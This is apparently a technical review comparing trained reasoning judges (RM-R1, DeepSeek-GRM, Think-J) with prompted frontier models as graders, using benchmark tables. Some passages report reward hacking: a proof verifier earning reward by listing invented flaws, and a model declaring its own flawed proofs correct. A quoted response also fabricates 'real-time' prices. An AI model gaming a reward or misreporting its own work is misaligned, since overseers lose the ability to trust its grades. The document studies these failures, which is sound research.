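Two judges built on the 14B model weighted their criteria differently and chose different answers. The judge trained by reinforcement learning alone weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30% and clarity at 30%. It favored A's wide range of symptoms, judged B's explanation possibly unnecessary and chose A. RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It judged A's "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss" atypical of the disease and chose B.

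Accuracy is the better first criterion for a medical question, and Chen and colleagues credit RM-R1's choice of it to knowledge acquired in distillation. But RM-R1 applied the criterion less well than it chose it. Vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, because the misshapen blood cells can block vessels in the retina. Swollen hands and feet are often an early sign in babies, and A lists them while B doesn't. The judge reached the labelled verdict partly for a mistaken reason, and would still have received a reward of +1. Even when a teacher model shows a judge what to look for, the judge needs medical knowledge that the rubric doesn't supply.

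### What each step added on RewardBench

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the recipe by adding the parts one at a time to the 32B model and testing each version on RewardBench.

| Version of the 32B judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
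| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and task sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Each later step adds 0.6 or 0.7 points, less than the margin of error of about 1.2 points on any one of these averages. The rubric and sorting steps also change the prompt, and the untrained model was not tested with the same prompt. Prompting a general model the same way may therefore produce some of the gain from these steps.

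The last step, which tests distillation, is weaker evidence for it than the average suggests. The average gives the four categories equal weight, although RewardBench has 358 chat pairs and 1,431 reasoning pairs. Distillation raised the chat score by 3 points, or about 11 pairs, which only recovered what reinforcement learning had lost. The reasoning score fell by 1.1 points, or about 16 pairs. Including small gains on hard chat and safety, the judge with distillation got almost exactly as many pairs right as the judge without it.

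This experiment gives little support to the claim that reinforcement learning is insufficient by itself, but it may not be a fair test either. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in weaker models, and they ran this experiment on their largest. Their training records for the 14B model support the claim better. Without distillation, the judge's outputs grew steadily longer as it learned to reason, and its reward then fell sharply near the end of training, whereas with distillation the reward rose smoothly throughout. The Xiaohongshu team had similar trouble in preliminary experiments, where a model trained by reinforcement learning from the start often failed to follow the steps in its prompt.

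### Three benchmarks together

A second experiment compares the written reasoning with training on verdicts only, again with the 32B model.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, about 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distillation only, the same pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Verdicts only, full data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
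| Distillation, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Distillation on a small subset outperformed verdict training on eight times as much data, and reinforcement learning then added 2 points to the average. Most of the advantage comes from RMB, the benchmark of everyday helpfulness and harmlessness. The distilled judge scored 72.0% there, but further training on verdicts alone lowered its score to 65.4%, so the judge seems to need to keep writing out its reasoning to keep the benefit. The five versions differ much less on RewardBench.

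This is good evidence that a judge does better when it learns to reason than when it learns only to answer. It doesn't settle the dispute with J1, because the table has no judge trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only the RewardBench experiment isolates distillation, and distillation made very little difference there.

Chen and colleagues also applied their reinforcement learning to Qwen models that had not copied any judgements but that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's general reasoning. The 32B version had the highest average in the paper, 81.5%. It scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, against 80.2% for the version that learned from Claude and o3, but only 69.8% against 73.0% on RMB. The 7B version trailed by more on RMB, with 55.1% against 66.4%. Copying how a strong model solves problems appears to help a judge check answers, while copying how a strong model judges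 appears to help it on preference tasks, especially if the judge is small.

### A few hundred good examples

Think-J provides the comparison that RM-R1's developers left out for small models. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without a start on a teacher's traces:

| Version of the 8B judge | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 707 traces only | 76.5 |
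| Online reinforcement learning only | 80.8 |
| 707 traces, then online reinforcement learning | 84.1 |

Adding the traces to reinforcement learning raised the score by 3.3 points, over five times the gain on RM-R1's 32B model. The traces helped most on reasoning pairs, where the score rose from 71.8% to 77.8%. So Chen and colleagues are probably right that a small model benefits from a teacher. But reinforcement learning alone produced 12 points of the 15.3-point gain, so calling it "insufficient" is too strong.

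This initial training also uses far fewer examples than RM-R1's. Huang and colleagues began with 10,000 pairs and kept the 1,496 that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. Removing near-duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels left 707, and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote the reasoning traces for them. Traces from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, worked much worse. The source of the pairs also mattered. Training on 1,000 random pairs from Chatbot Arena left the 8B judge at 68.3%, no better than untrained, while 1,000 random pairs from Skywork's data brought it to 75.4%. Using only pairs the model had judged wrongly raised this slightly, to 76.1%.

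Curation may also matter more than quantity in the later training. Think-J's 32B judge, which has the same base model as RM-R1, scored 90.5% on RewardBench after training on 9,832 examples in total, while RM-R1 scored 91.4% after training on about 72,000.

A judge can also write its own starting examples. Xu et al., whose judges run code while they reason, compared a judge that started from about 10,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with one that had no teacher. They first trained the teacher-free judge with reinforcement learning, then had it write four outputs per question and kept the shortest or simplest correct one. They fine-tuned the original model on these outputs and repeated the reinforcement learning.

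On PPE Correctness, the teacher-free 8B judge scored 75.7%, against 73.0% for the one with a teacher. On IFBench, which tests how well judges check whether answers follow instructions, the teacher-free judge scored lower, at 68.9% against 74.3%. The two were about level on JudgeBench. The teacher-free judge went through more rounds of reinforcement learning, which could explain part of its lead on PPE. For judges of this size, a teacher seems to be a convenient but unnecessary source of good first examples.

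### The judges missing from the comparison

The best RM-R1 judge outscored much larger models, averaging 81.5% on the three benchmarks against 77.7% for prompted GPT-4o, 73.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper claims a lead of "up to 4.9%", which matches the relative gap to GPT-4o; the absolute gap is 3.8 percentage points. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on RMB, though, at 73.8%.

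None of these three is a reasoning model. The paper shows that a trained reasoning judge can beat prompted chat models from 2024, but it doesn't test a prompted reasoning judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were obvious candidates because they wrote the training traces, but neither appears in the results. The paper therefore doesn't show whether RM-R1 matches the models it learned from, and it gives a builder who could prompt o3 no evidence for training a judge instead.

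Xu et al. later compared RM-R1 with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before it answers. The RM-R1 version built on DeepSeek's 32B model scored higher on JudgeBench (78.4% to 75.4%) and RM-Bench (83.9% to 81.9%), but lower on RewardBench (90.9% to 93.4%) and much lower on IFBench (60.4% to 69.3%). Flash was the smaller, faster model in Google's 2025 range, so this even split is little evidence of how RM-R1 would compare with the strongest prompted judges.

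A student that copies a teacher's reasoning also picks up some of its preferences. If o3 overrates helpfulness or Claude leans towards caution, the student will partly do the same, and the later reward corrects this only where the labels disagree. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) measured a related problem, that judges favour irrelevant features such as length or a confident tone, and found significant biases in both generative and scalar judges. The paper then trained judges on pairs in which the worse response had deliberately been given such a feature. For generative judges it used reinforcement learning, which reduced the biases while largely preserving general accuracy. The same method might correct a preference picked up from a teacher, provided the developer knows which one to look for.

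The inheritance matters most when the judge reviews work by a model related to its teacher. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that a student's outputs often preserve identifiable traces of the teacher, so two models may agree because of shared ancestry rather than independent reasoning. If the housing charity's drafting agent is a Claude model and its reviewer learned from Claude's judgements, both may make the same mistake about notice periods. Prompting Claude to review the draft would carry the same risk, but the charity would at least know that the drafter and reviewer were related, which a small judge's name may not reveal.

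## The case for training a judge to gain from repeated sampling: DeepSeek-GRM

Asking a judge the same question several times helps only if its attempts go wrong in different ways. If each attempt is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three attempts is right about 65% of the time. Liu and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, argue that a judge must first be trained to write sound criteria that vary from one attempt to the next before repeated sampling helps.

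DeepSeek-GRM is built on Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model. For each question, it writes a list of weighted criteria, which the developers call principles. It analyses every response against them and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The developers call this pointwise judging, but the judge reads all the responses together, so their order can affect the result.

In one published example, a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies and metaphors. The judge gives 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage of the subject, 20% to clarity and 20% to how engaging the answer is. It scores the two answers 8 and 9, and the higher score goes to the answer labelled as better. A scalar reward model trained on the same data preferred the other answer. The judge's prompt lists four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, detail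 and relevance) and asks for others that suit the question.

### Good principles and bad ones

The idea came from a small experiment with GPT-4o and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B. Each model judged pairs of responses from Chat Hard, a RewardBench category, and IFEval, the part of PPE that tests instruction following. Each did so under three conditions: with no principles, with principles it had written itself, and with principles GPT-4o had written that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict.

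| Judge and benchmark | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's own principles barely help it judge, while well-chosen ones help significantly. GPT-4o did gain little from its own principles, but Gemma gained almost 5 points on Chat Hard from its own. The well-chosen principles were selected with a filter that needs the correct answer to the question being judged, so nobody could use it in practice. GPT-4o's gain of 1.7 points on Chat Hard is also only about 8 of 456 pairs. The experiment shows that better principles could improve a judge, but not whether training can produce them.

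### Two stages of training

The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, begins with a stage called rejective fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V2.5, a much larger model with 236 billion parameters, judged each training item three times, writing principles and a critique each time. The developers discarded every attempt whose scores did not match the label. They also dropped items that all three attempts got right, because those were too easy.

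DeepSeek-V2.5 rarely reached the right answer on some items, so the developers also sampled attempts with a hint in the prompt that identified the best response. They found that these critiques sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, where a model given the answer has little need to work it out. The traces that o3 rewrote for RM-R1 have the same weakness.

This produced 186,000 critiques. The developers mixed them with about 1.07 million general instruction examples, because their judge started from a version of Gemma that had not been instruction-tuned. DeepSeek-GRM first learns by copying a stronger model, as RM-R1 does.

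The second stage is GRPO on 237,000 items, with four outputs per item. If j is the response that the label marks as best and S is the score the judge gives, the reward for an output is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_j > S_k \text{ for every other response } k \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tie therefore earns the same reward as a wrong verdict. Some training items have only one response, to a question with a checkable answer. For these items, the judge must give a 1 to a correct response and a 0 to an incorrect one.

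The developers gave no reward for correct formatting. They relied instead on GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is weighted by a coefficient, β. They tried β at 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and 0.08 was the most stable. With smaller values, the judge's performance tended to collapse on a few categories, such as ordinary chat and harmlessness. Since 0.08 was the largest value they tried, a stronger penalty might have worked better. J1's developers, by contrast, removed the penalty for their 70B judge.

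Reinforcement learning made the judge's outputs longer mainly on reasoning questions. Their length hardly changed on chat questions and fell slightly on safety questions, so the judge seems to have learned when longer outputs are useful. The two training stages took about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs.

### Adding up the scores

To combine several attempts, the user adds up each response's scores and picks the response with the highest total. With k attempts,

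$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the score that attempt j gives response i. The paper includes a real example with three attempts. The task is to write a JavaScript function for a number sequence. Response 2 is correct, while Response 1 adds an extra term to every odd-numbered entry after the first.

| Attempt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Meta reward model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
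| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The first attempt wrongly marks both programs as incorrect and ends in a tie, so a user who had stopped there would have had to choose at random. The other two attempts identify the extra term in Response 1 and accept Response 2.

The judge sees the responses in shuffled order to offset position bias. In this example, though, the judge preferred the correct program both times it came first and declared a tie the one time it came second. Three attempts are too few to show whether the order mattered.

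A sum uses more information than a majority vote. Suppose three attempts score two drafts 7–6, 7–6 and 3–9. A majority vote picks the first draft by two to one, while the totals of 17 and 21 favour the second. The sum gives a better result if the third attempt found a real fault that the others missed, but a worse one if the fault was imaginary. The sum depends on the margins between scores, which the training reward ignores, as J1's reward does.

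### A second model to discard weak critiques

Liu and colleagues handle bad attempts with a meta reward model, a second copy of Gemma-2-27B that they trained to output a single number. From the question, the responses, and the judge's principles and critique, it estimates whether the judge scored the right response highest. They trained it on attempts by DeepSeek-V2.5 without hints and on attempts by DeepSeek-GRM itself, so that its training data would include the kind of critique it would later filter. The user then sums the scores from only the better-rated half of the attempts. In the JavaScript example, the meta reward model gave by far its lowest rating to the attempt with the false claim.

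The meta reward model, like the judge, learns from outcomes, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason counts as a good one. Because the meta reward model is also given the question and responses, it may partly be acting as a second judge. Compared with plain voting, keeping only the top-rated attempt of 32 raised the score on PPE Correctness from 60.4% to 65.2% but lowered the score on RMB from 69.7% to 65.2%. The paper's ordinary scalar model is also strong on PPE Correctness and weak on RMB, so some of the benefit may come from adding a scalar model's scores.

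### One attempt on four benchmarks

The main comparison averages scores on RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB. The table shows single-pass results. All the judges except GPT-4o start from Gemma-2-27B.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
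| Scalar model comparing pairs | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Scalar model, Bradley–Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Generative judge that picks a winner | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |

According to the paper's appendix, the judge in the last row had the same fine-tuning on filtered critiques and the same reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-GRM, although the paper calls it "LLM-as-a-Judge", a name that usually means a model prompted without any training. It names the best response instead of scoring each one, and it could use only the paired data in the second stage. The 2.1-point gap between the two therefore measures the effect of the scoring format and the extra data, not what a builder would gain by training a judge instead of prompting the base model.

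GPT-4o scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM in a single pass, almost entirely because of their RMB results. DeepSeek-GRM overtook it only with repeated sampling and the meta reward model, which raised its average to as much as 72.8. The only prompted reasoning judge in the paper is DeepSeek-R1, which the team tested on just 300 RewardBench items.

A single benchmark can mislead. The scalar models beat DeepSeek-GRM on PPE Correctness, but the Bradley–Terry model scored only 51.0% on RMB's harmlessness pairs, against 76.1% for DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-GRM performs more evenly across subjects, except on PPE's coding pairs, where it scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. When the developers gave it the correct answers to PPE's questions, its score on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. It could compare a response with a correct answer but often couldn't work out the answer itself.

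A reviewer often has only one draft to check, and in this setting the comparison with the base model is more direct. ReaLMistake is a benchmark of single responses, some of which contain errors. It measures roughly how often a judge scores a sound response higher than a faulty one. Instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B scored 65.8%, DeepSeek-GRM 72.2% and GPT-4o 74.3%, so training closed about three-quarters of the gap between Gemma and GPT-4o.

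### Which parts of the recipe mattered

The developers also removed parts of the recipe and measured the same four-benchmark average in a single pass.

| Version of the 27B judge | Average |
|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, without the filtered critiques | 68.7 |
| Filtered critiques, without reinforcement learning | 68.8 |
| Both (DeepSeek-GRM) | 69.9 |
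| Both, but without writing principles | 67.5 |

The first row is the closest the paper comes to an untrained judge across all four benchmarks. The full recipe scores 3.8 points higher, and either stage alone gives about 2.6 points of that gain. Liu and colleagues say they were surprised that reinforcement learning worked so well without starting from the filtered critiques. This result supports J1's developers against the RM-R1 paper's claim that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, although starting with the critiques still added 1.2 points.

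Writing principles clearly helps, since the judge scored 2.4 points lower without it. It is less clear that principles are the reason repeated sampling helps. With eight attempts, DeepSeek-GRM scored 70.6, which was 2.6 points higher than the judge that wrote no principles. The gap was almost as large with a single attempt, so the principles improved each verdict but added little to the gain from voting. This is weak support for the paper's central idea. The remaining evidence is that voting over eight attempts scored 2.7 points higher than one random attempt for DeepSeek-GRM, compared with 0.6 points higher for the judge that picks a winner.

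Training the judge without any examples from the MATH dataset lowered its score on Chat Hard from 78.3% to 70.4%, but slightly raised its score on ordinary chat. As with EvalPlanner, practice on problems with definite answers seems to help a judge with harder everyday questions.

For someone who prefers to prompt a strong model, the most useful result is in the appendix. GPT-4o improved from 76.1% to 78.1% on Chat Hard and from 56.0% to 58.3% on IFEval when given principles written by DeepSeek-GRM. These unfiltered principles worked slightly better than the filtered ones GPT-4o had written. The gains are small, but they suggest that a builder could train a small model to write the principles and use a larger one to judge.

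### When the verdict is right and the critique is wrong

One failure that Liu and colleagues publish shows the limits of rewarding only verdicts. A user asks for cryptocurrency tips with live prices, then complains that the prices are wrong. One response admits that it has no access to live data and explains how to look the prices up. The other apologises and gives a new list of "real-time" prices. The judge rates the first response higher, by 7 to 5, but the second is labelled as better.

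In its critique, the judge calls the second response's prices accurate, though it had no way to check them. Its verdict is easier to defend than the label, since nothing in the exchange shows that the new prices were better than the old ones. In training, this output would have received −1 for its verdict, regardless of its critique.

More recent research has tried to train the critique as well as the verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a judge trained only on outcomes can write evaluations that rationalise a verdict it would have given anyway. Its judge, STEP-GRM, is also trained on how it constructs a rubric and judges each criterion. The paper reports more correct intermediate judgements and better results when the judge supplies the reward for training another model. *EnGRICH* (2026) adds human-written critiques to only a small part of the training data,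 because writing them for every item would cost too much, and tries to carry over what they focus on.

DeepSeek met the same problem in mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier with GRPO to read a proof, list its problems and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored the first training proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. The researchers realised that a verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing invented flaws.

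They therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the problems in an analysis really exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the true improvement may be smaller.

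Unlike Liu and colleagues' meta reward model, the meta-verifier has to give reasons, and it learns from experts' ratings of the analysis itself. Shao and colleagues also combine repeated attempts differently. To label new proofs automatically, they take the analyses with the lowest score and accept that score if the meta-verifier confirms enough of them, so a few confirmed errors can outweigh many analyses that found nothing. This would suit the housing charity's reviewer better than adding up scores, because one attempt that spots the wrong notice period should count for more than several that miss it.

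### What DeepSeek uses now

DeepSeek has kept the generative judge but changed much of the rest of the method. The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 follows a fixed rubric instead of writing its own principles. Repeated sampling remains important, with up to 64 analyses of each proof. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the company's newer general models, the developers stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. They wrote rubrics to guide the training data and applied reinforcement learning directly to a generative reward model.

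The paragraph on this judge mentions neither Self-Principled Critique Tuning nor voting, and it gives no accuracy figures. DeepSeek claims that the scores are very robust and that the judge needed only a small set of human annotations, but gives no comparison to support this. The claims are therefore much weaker evidence of how well the judge works than of what DeepSeek chose to build. Liu and colleagues had warned that generative judges were too slow for large-scale use in reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek evidently found the speed acceptable.

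Other developers have moved in a similar direction. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the published accounts of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that the companies often document these practices only in part. *ConsistRM* (2026) credits DeepSeek-GRM with inspiring later work but criticises judges of this kind for needing labelled data and several stages of training. It instead takes training signals from the consistency of a judge's own outputs. *CE-RM* (2026) still scores each response separately but optimises its judge with unified criteria.

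DeepSeek-V4 scores its own answers during training, and its developers train it to write and to judge at the same time. When a user prompts such a model to review a draft, it is hard to say whether the judge is trained or prompted, since the developer has already trained the model to judge. The model may also miss the same errors when scoring that it made when writing. Shao and colleagues saw a version of this problem when their model had to write a proof and assess it in one go. It tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws, and it became a reliable critic of its own proofs only after they trained it to assess them honestly.

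## The case for prompting a frontier reasoning model

A builder who prompts a model like DeepSeek-V4 benefits from its developers' training on judging without doing any. The argument for stopping there has four premises:

- Judging a hard answer is largely a matter of solving the problem.
- Frontier reasoning models solve more problems than any judge of 8 to 70 billion parameters.
- A prompt can state new criteria at once, while a trained judge may need new data.
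- Each new release gives the builder a better reviewer without retraining.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, looked for the best grader of written competition-math proofs by comparing models, instructions and supporting material, without training any model. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) grades factual answers with prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's reason for choosing a strong judge is that a weaker one may accept a very long wrong answer as correct, and if its grades serve as rewards, the model in training learns to write such answers.

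### Judging and solving

The best evidence that judging depends on solving comes from *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well several generative reward models solved and judged problems from PPE. Models that solved more problems also judged better. Putting the correct answer in the prompt raised every model's judging accuracy to about 95%, much as DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose when its developers gave it the answers.

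However, the models also misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems that they could solve. Let s be the share of problems a judge can solve and g the share of those that it still misjudges. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy on pairs is

$$s(1-g) + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Suppose a small judge can solve 50% of the problems and a frontier model can solve 90%. If each misjudges answers to 15% of the problems it can solve and is right half the time on the rest, their accuracies are 67.5% and 81.5%. Training the small judge to make no mistakes on the problems it can solve would raise its accuracy only to 75%. But if the frontier model misjudged answers to 35% of the problems it can solve, its accuracy would be 63.5%, below the small judge's 67.5%. The case for prompting therefore depends on the frontier model using its problem-solving ability when it judges.

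Sun and colleagues found that models solve problems less well when judging than when only solving them. To narrow this gap, they trained a 7B judge to write its own solution first, with half of the reward for the solution and half for the verdict. This narrowed the gap by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when only the verdict earned a reward. A prompt can also ask for a solution first, but prompting can't reward the judge for getting it right.

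*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between solving and grading on university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them from 0 to 1. Seven prompted judges then graded the same proofs. Four were clearly too generous. Their average scores were higher than the experts' by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

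Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee reliable grading. Their figures partly support prompting a reasoning model, though, because Claude Opus 4.5, the only one of the four judges that can reason at length, was the least generous. The other three are ordinary chat models. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 overscored by 0.18, which is more than the difference between the scores for a proof with a real gap (0.75) and one with a minor presentation flaw (0.9).

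The frontier models' lead in solving problems also varies by subject. In QEDBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on ordinary differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. Newer models may vary less. The lead matters less on easy tasks, because a small judge can solve them too. For example, checking a notice period against a tenancy agreement included in the prompt mostly takes careful reading.

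### Changing the criteria

If the housing charity decides that every reply must also mention the free advice line, it can add a sentence to a prompted reviewer's prompt. Some specialised judges can't take such an instruction. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) found that Prometheus 2, a 7B model fine-tuned for judging, behaved unexpectedly with every custom prompt, so they had to use its developers' own. J1 and RM-R1 accept a wider range of instructions, but they were trained almost entirely on choosing the better of two responses.

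*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) tested how well judges estimate an agent's progress toward its goal after each step in five text-based environments. Small scalar reward models made 138% larger errors in environments they hadn't trained on. An error of 0 is perfect, and 0.707 means no correlation with true progress. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, the error was 0.305 for a model trained there and 0.47 to 0.66 for models trained on one of the other environments. A prompted Qwen3-14B with no training on the task had an error of 0.542 without reasoning and 0.371 with it.

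In this comparison, prompted models did better in an unfamiliar setting and trained models did better in a familiar one. The trained models had only 1.5 billion parameters and wrote no reasoning, so a trained reasoning judge might do better in unfamiliar settings than they did.

Adapting a trained judge can also take little labelled data. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B judge in *JudgePanel*, then adapted it to each new domain with 200 to 500 labelled examples. Its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench and from 91.3% to 93.3% on RewardBench. A careful builder needs some labelled examples anyway to check whether a prompt works.

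### What the prompt changes when the model stays the same

Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 competition problems, and experts scored them from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the proofs with different supporting material. A reference solution is a correct proof, and a marking scheme lists the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them. The table shows how far, on average, each model's scores were from the experts'.

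| Judge | No material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

The marking scheme alone cut the error by 35% to 54%. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme helped only o3. The choice of model still mattered a great deal, as GPT-4o with a marking scheme did slightly worse than o3 with no material. Without material, every model scored too high, by 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o.

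The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the experts used the same marking schemes to score the proofs. Part of the gain may come from learning what the experts were looking for, which is still useful to a builder who has experts to imitate. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from existing solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them high quality, so a builder doesn't have to write each one by hand.

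In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result with ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models judged whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were correct, using a minimal prompt, a short one with examples, and a long one that added principles and a step-by-step procedure. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and changing the prompt moved it by only 0.4 points.

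But every judge in this experiment also saw the verified answer, so all the prompts gave the same information. In contrast, Ma and colleagues' marking schemes gave the judge information it lacked. Adding the tenancy agreement to a prompt should therefore help more than polishing the instructions.

The wording of the prompt changed the kind of mistake the judge made. With the minimal prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge passed, and with the long prompt 52.4% were. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 mistakes on 600 answers, so the long prompt would reduce wrong answers passed from about 17 to 11 and increase right answers rejected from about 4 to 10. The charity would probably accept that trade, since a rejected draft takes up a few minutes of a staff member's time, while a wrong notice period could lead to a tenant losing their home.

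*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared additions to the prompt with letting small models reason. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B averaged 79.1% across RewardBench's four categories. Seven worked examples raised this to 83.6%, a rubric to 84.0% and a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85.3%. Reasoning with the plain prompt raised it to 89.7%.

The exception was safety, where the rubric scored 95.3% and reasoning scored 87.7%. Whether a model should have refused a request depends on somebody's policy, and a judge can't work out an unstated policy by thinking for longer. The same would be true of many of the charity's house rules.

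### New releases and rented models

The move from GPT-4o to o3 in the proof experiment shows how much a new model can improve a reviewer without any training by its user. Moving from o3 to GPT-5 changed little, with errors of 1.68 and 1.71 when the models were given no material. A new release can also change the kind of mistakes a reviewer makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff examined 124 answers on which at least 90% of the judges, but not all, agreed. On these answers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra erred only by rejecting right answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by passing wrong ones. A builder who switched between them might see little change in accuracy but a large change in which answers passed.

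A provider can also change a rented model without notice, withdraw it or tighten its filters. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop o1, o1-mini and o3-mini from their tests because content filters blocked the harmful-looking texts the models were supposed to judge. A charity whose tenants describe threats or violence could have the same problem.

Builders can reduce these risks by requesting a dated version, as *Behavioral Plasticity* did with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, and by testing each replacement on a fixed set of labelled cases. Builders who run a model with public weights, such as GLM-5.3, on their own machines avoid the risks altogether. They give up some of the convenience of renting, though, and still have to redo the tests to benefit from a newer model.

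### Preferences and shared mistakes

A model that solves problems well can still be poor at predicting what people like. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, with the choices developers made between pairs of code completions, edits and chat answers. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict regardless of the order in which the two options appeared, the best judge in each setting agreed with the developers 68% of the time on completions, 56% on edits and 67% on chat. In chat, the judges tended to favour longer explanations and the developers shorter ones.

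Specialised judges were no better overall. Atla Selene 1, a fine-tuned 70B judge, had the top chat score of 67.4%, but across all the chat pairs it scored only 24.4%, against 57.6% for GPT-5 mini. None of the fine-tuned judges in the study was trained the way J1 or RM-R1 was, so the results are little evidence about those two. Part of the problem is that people also disagree. On 30 examples per setting, a majority of other annotators agreed with the original developer between 67% and 83% of the time.

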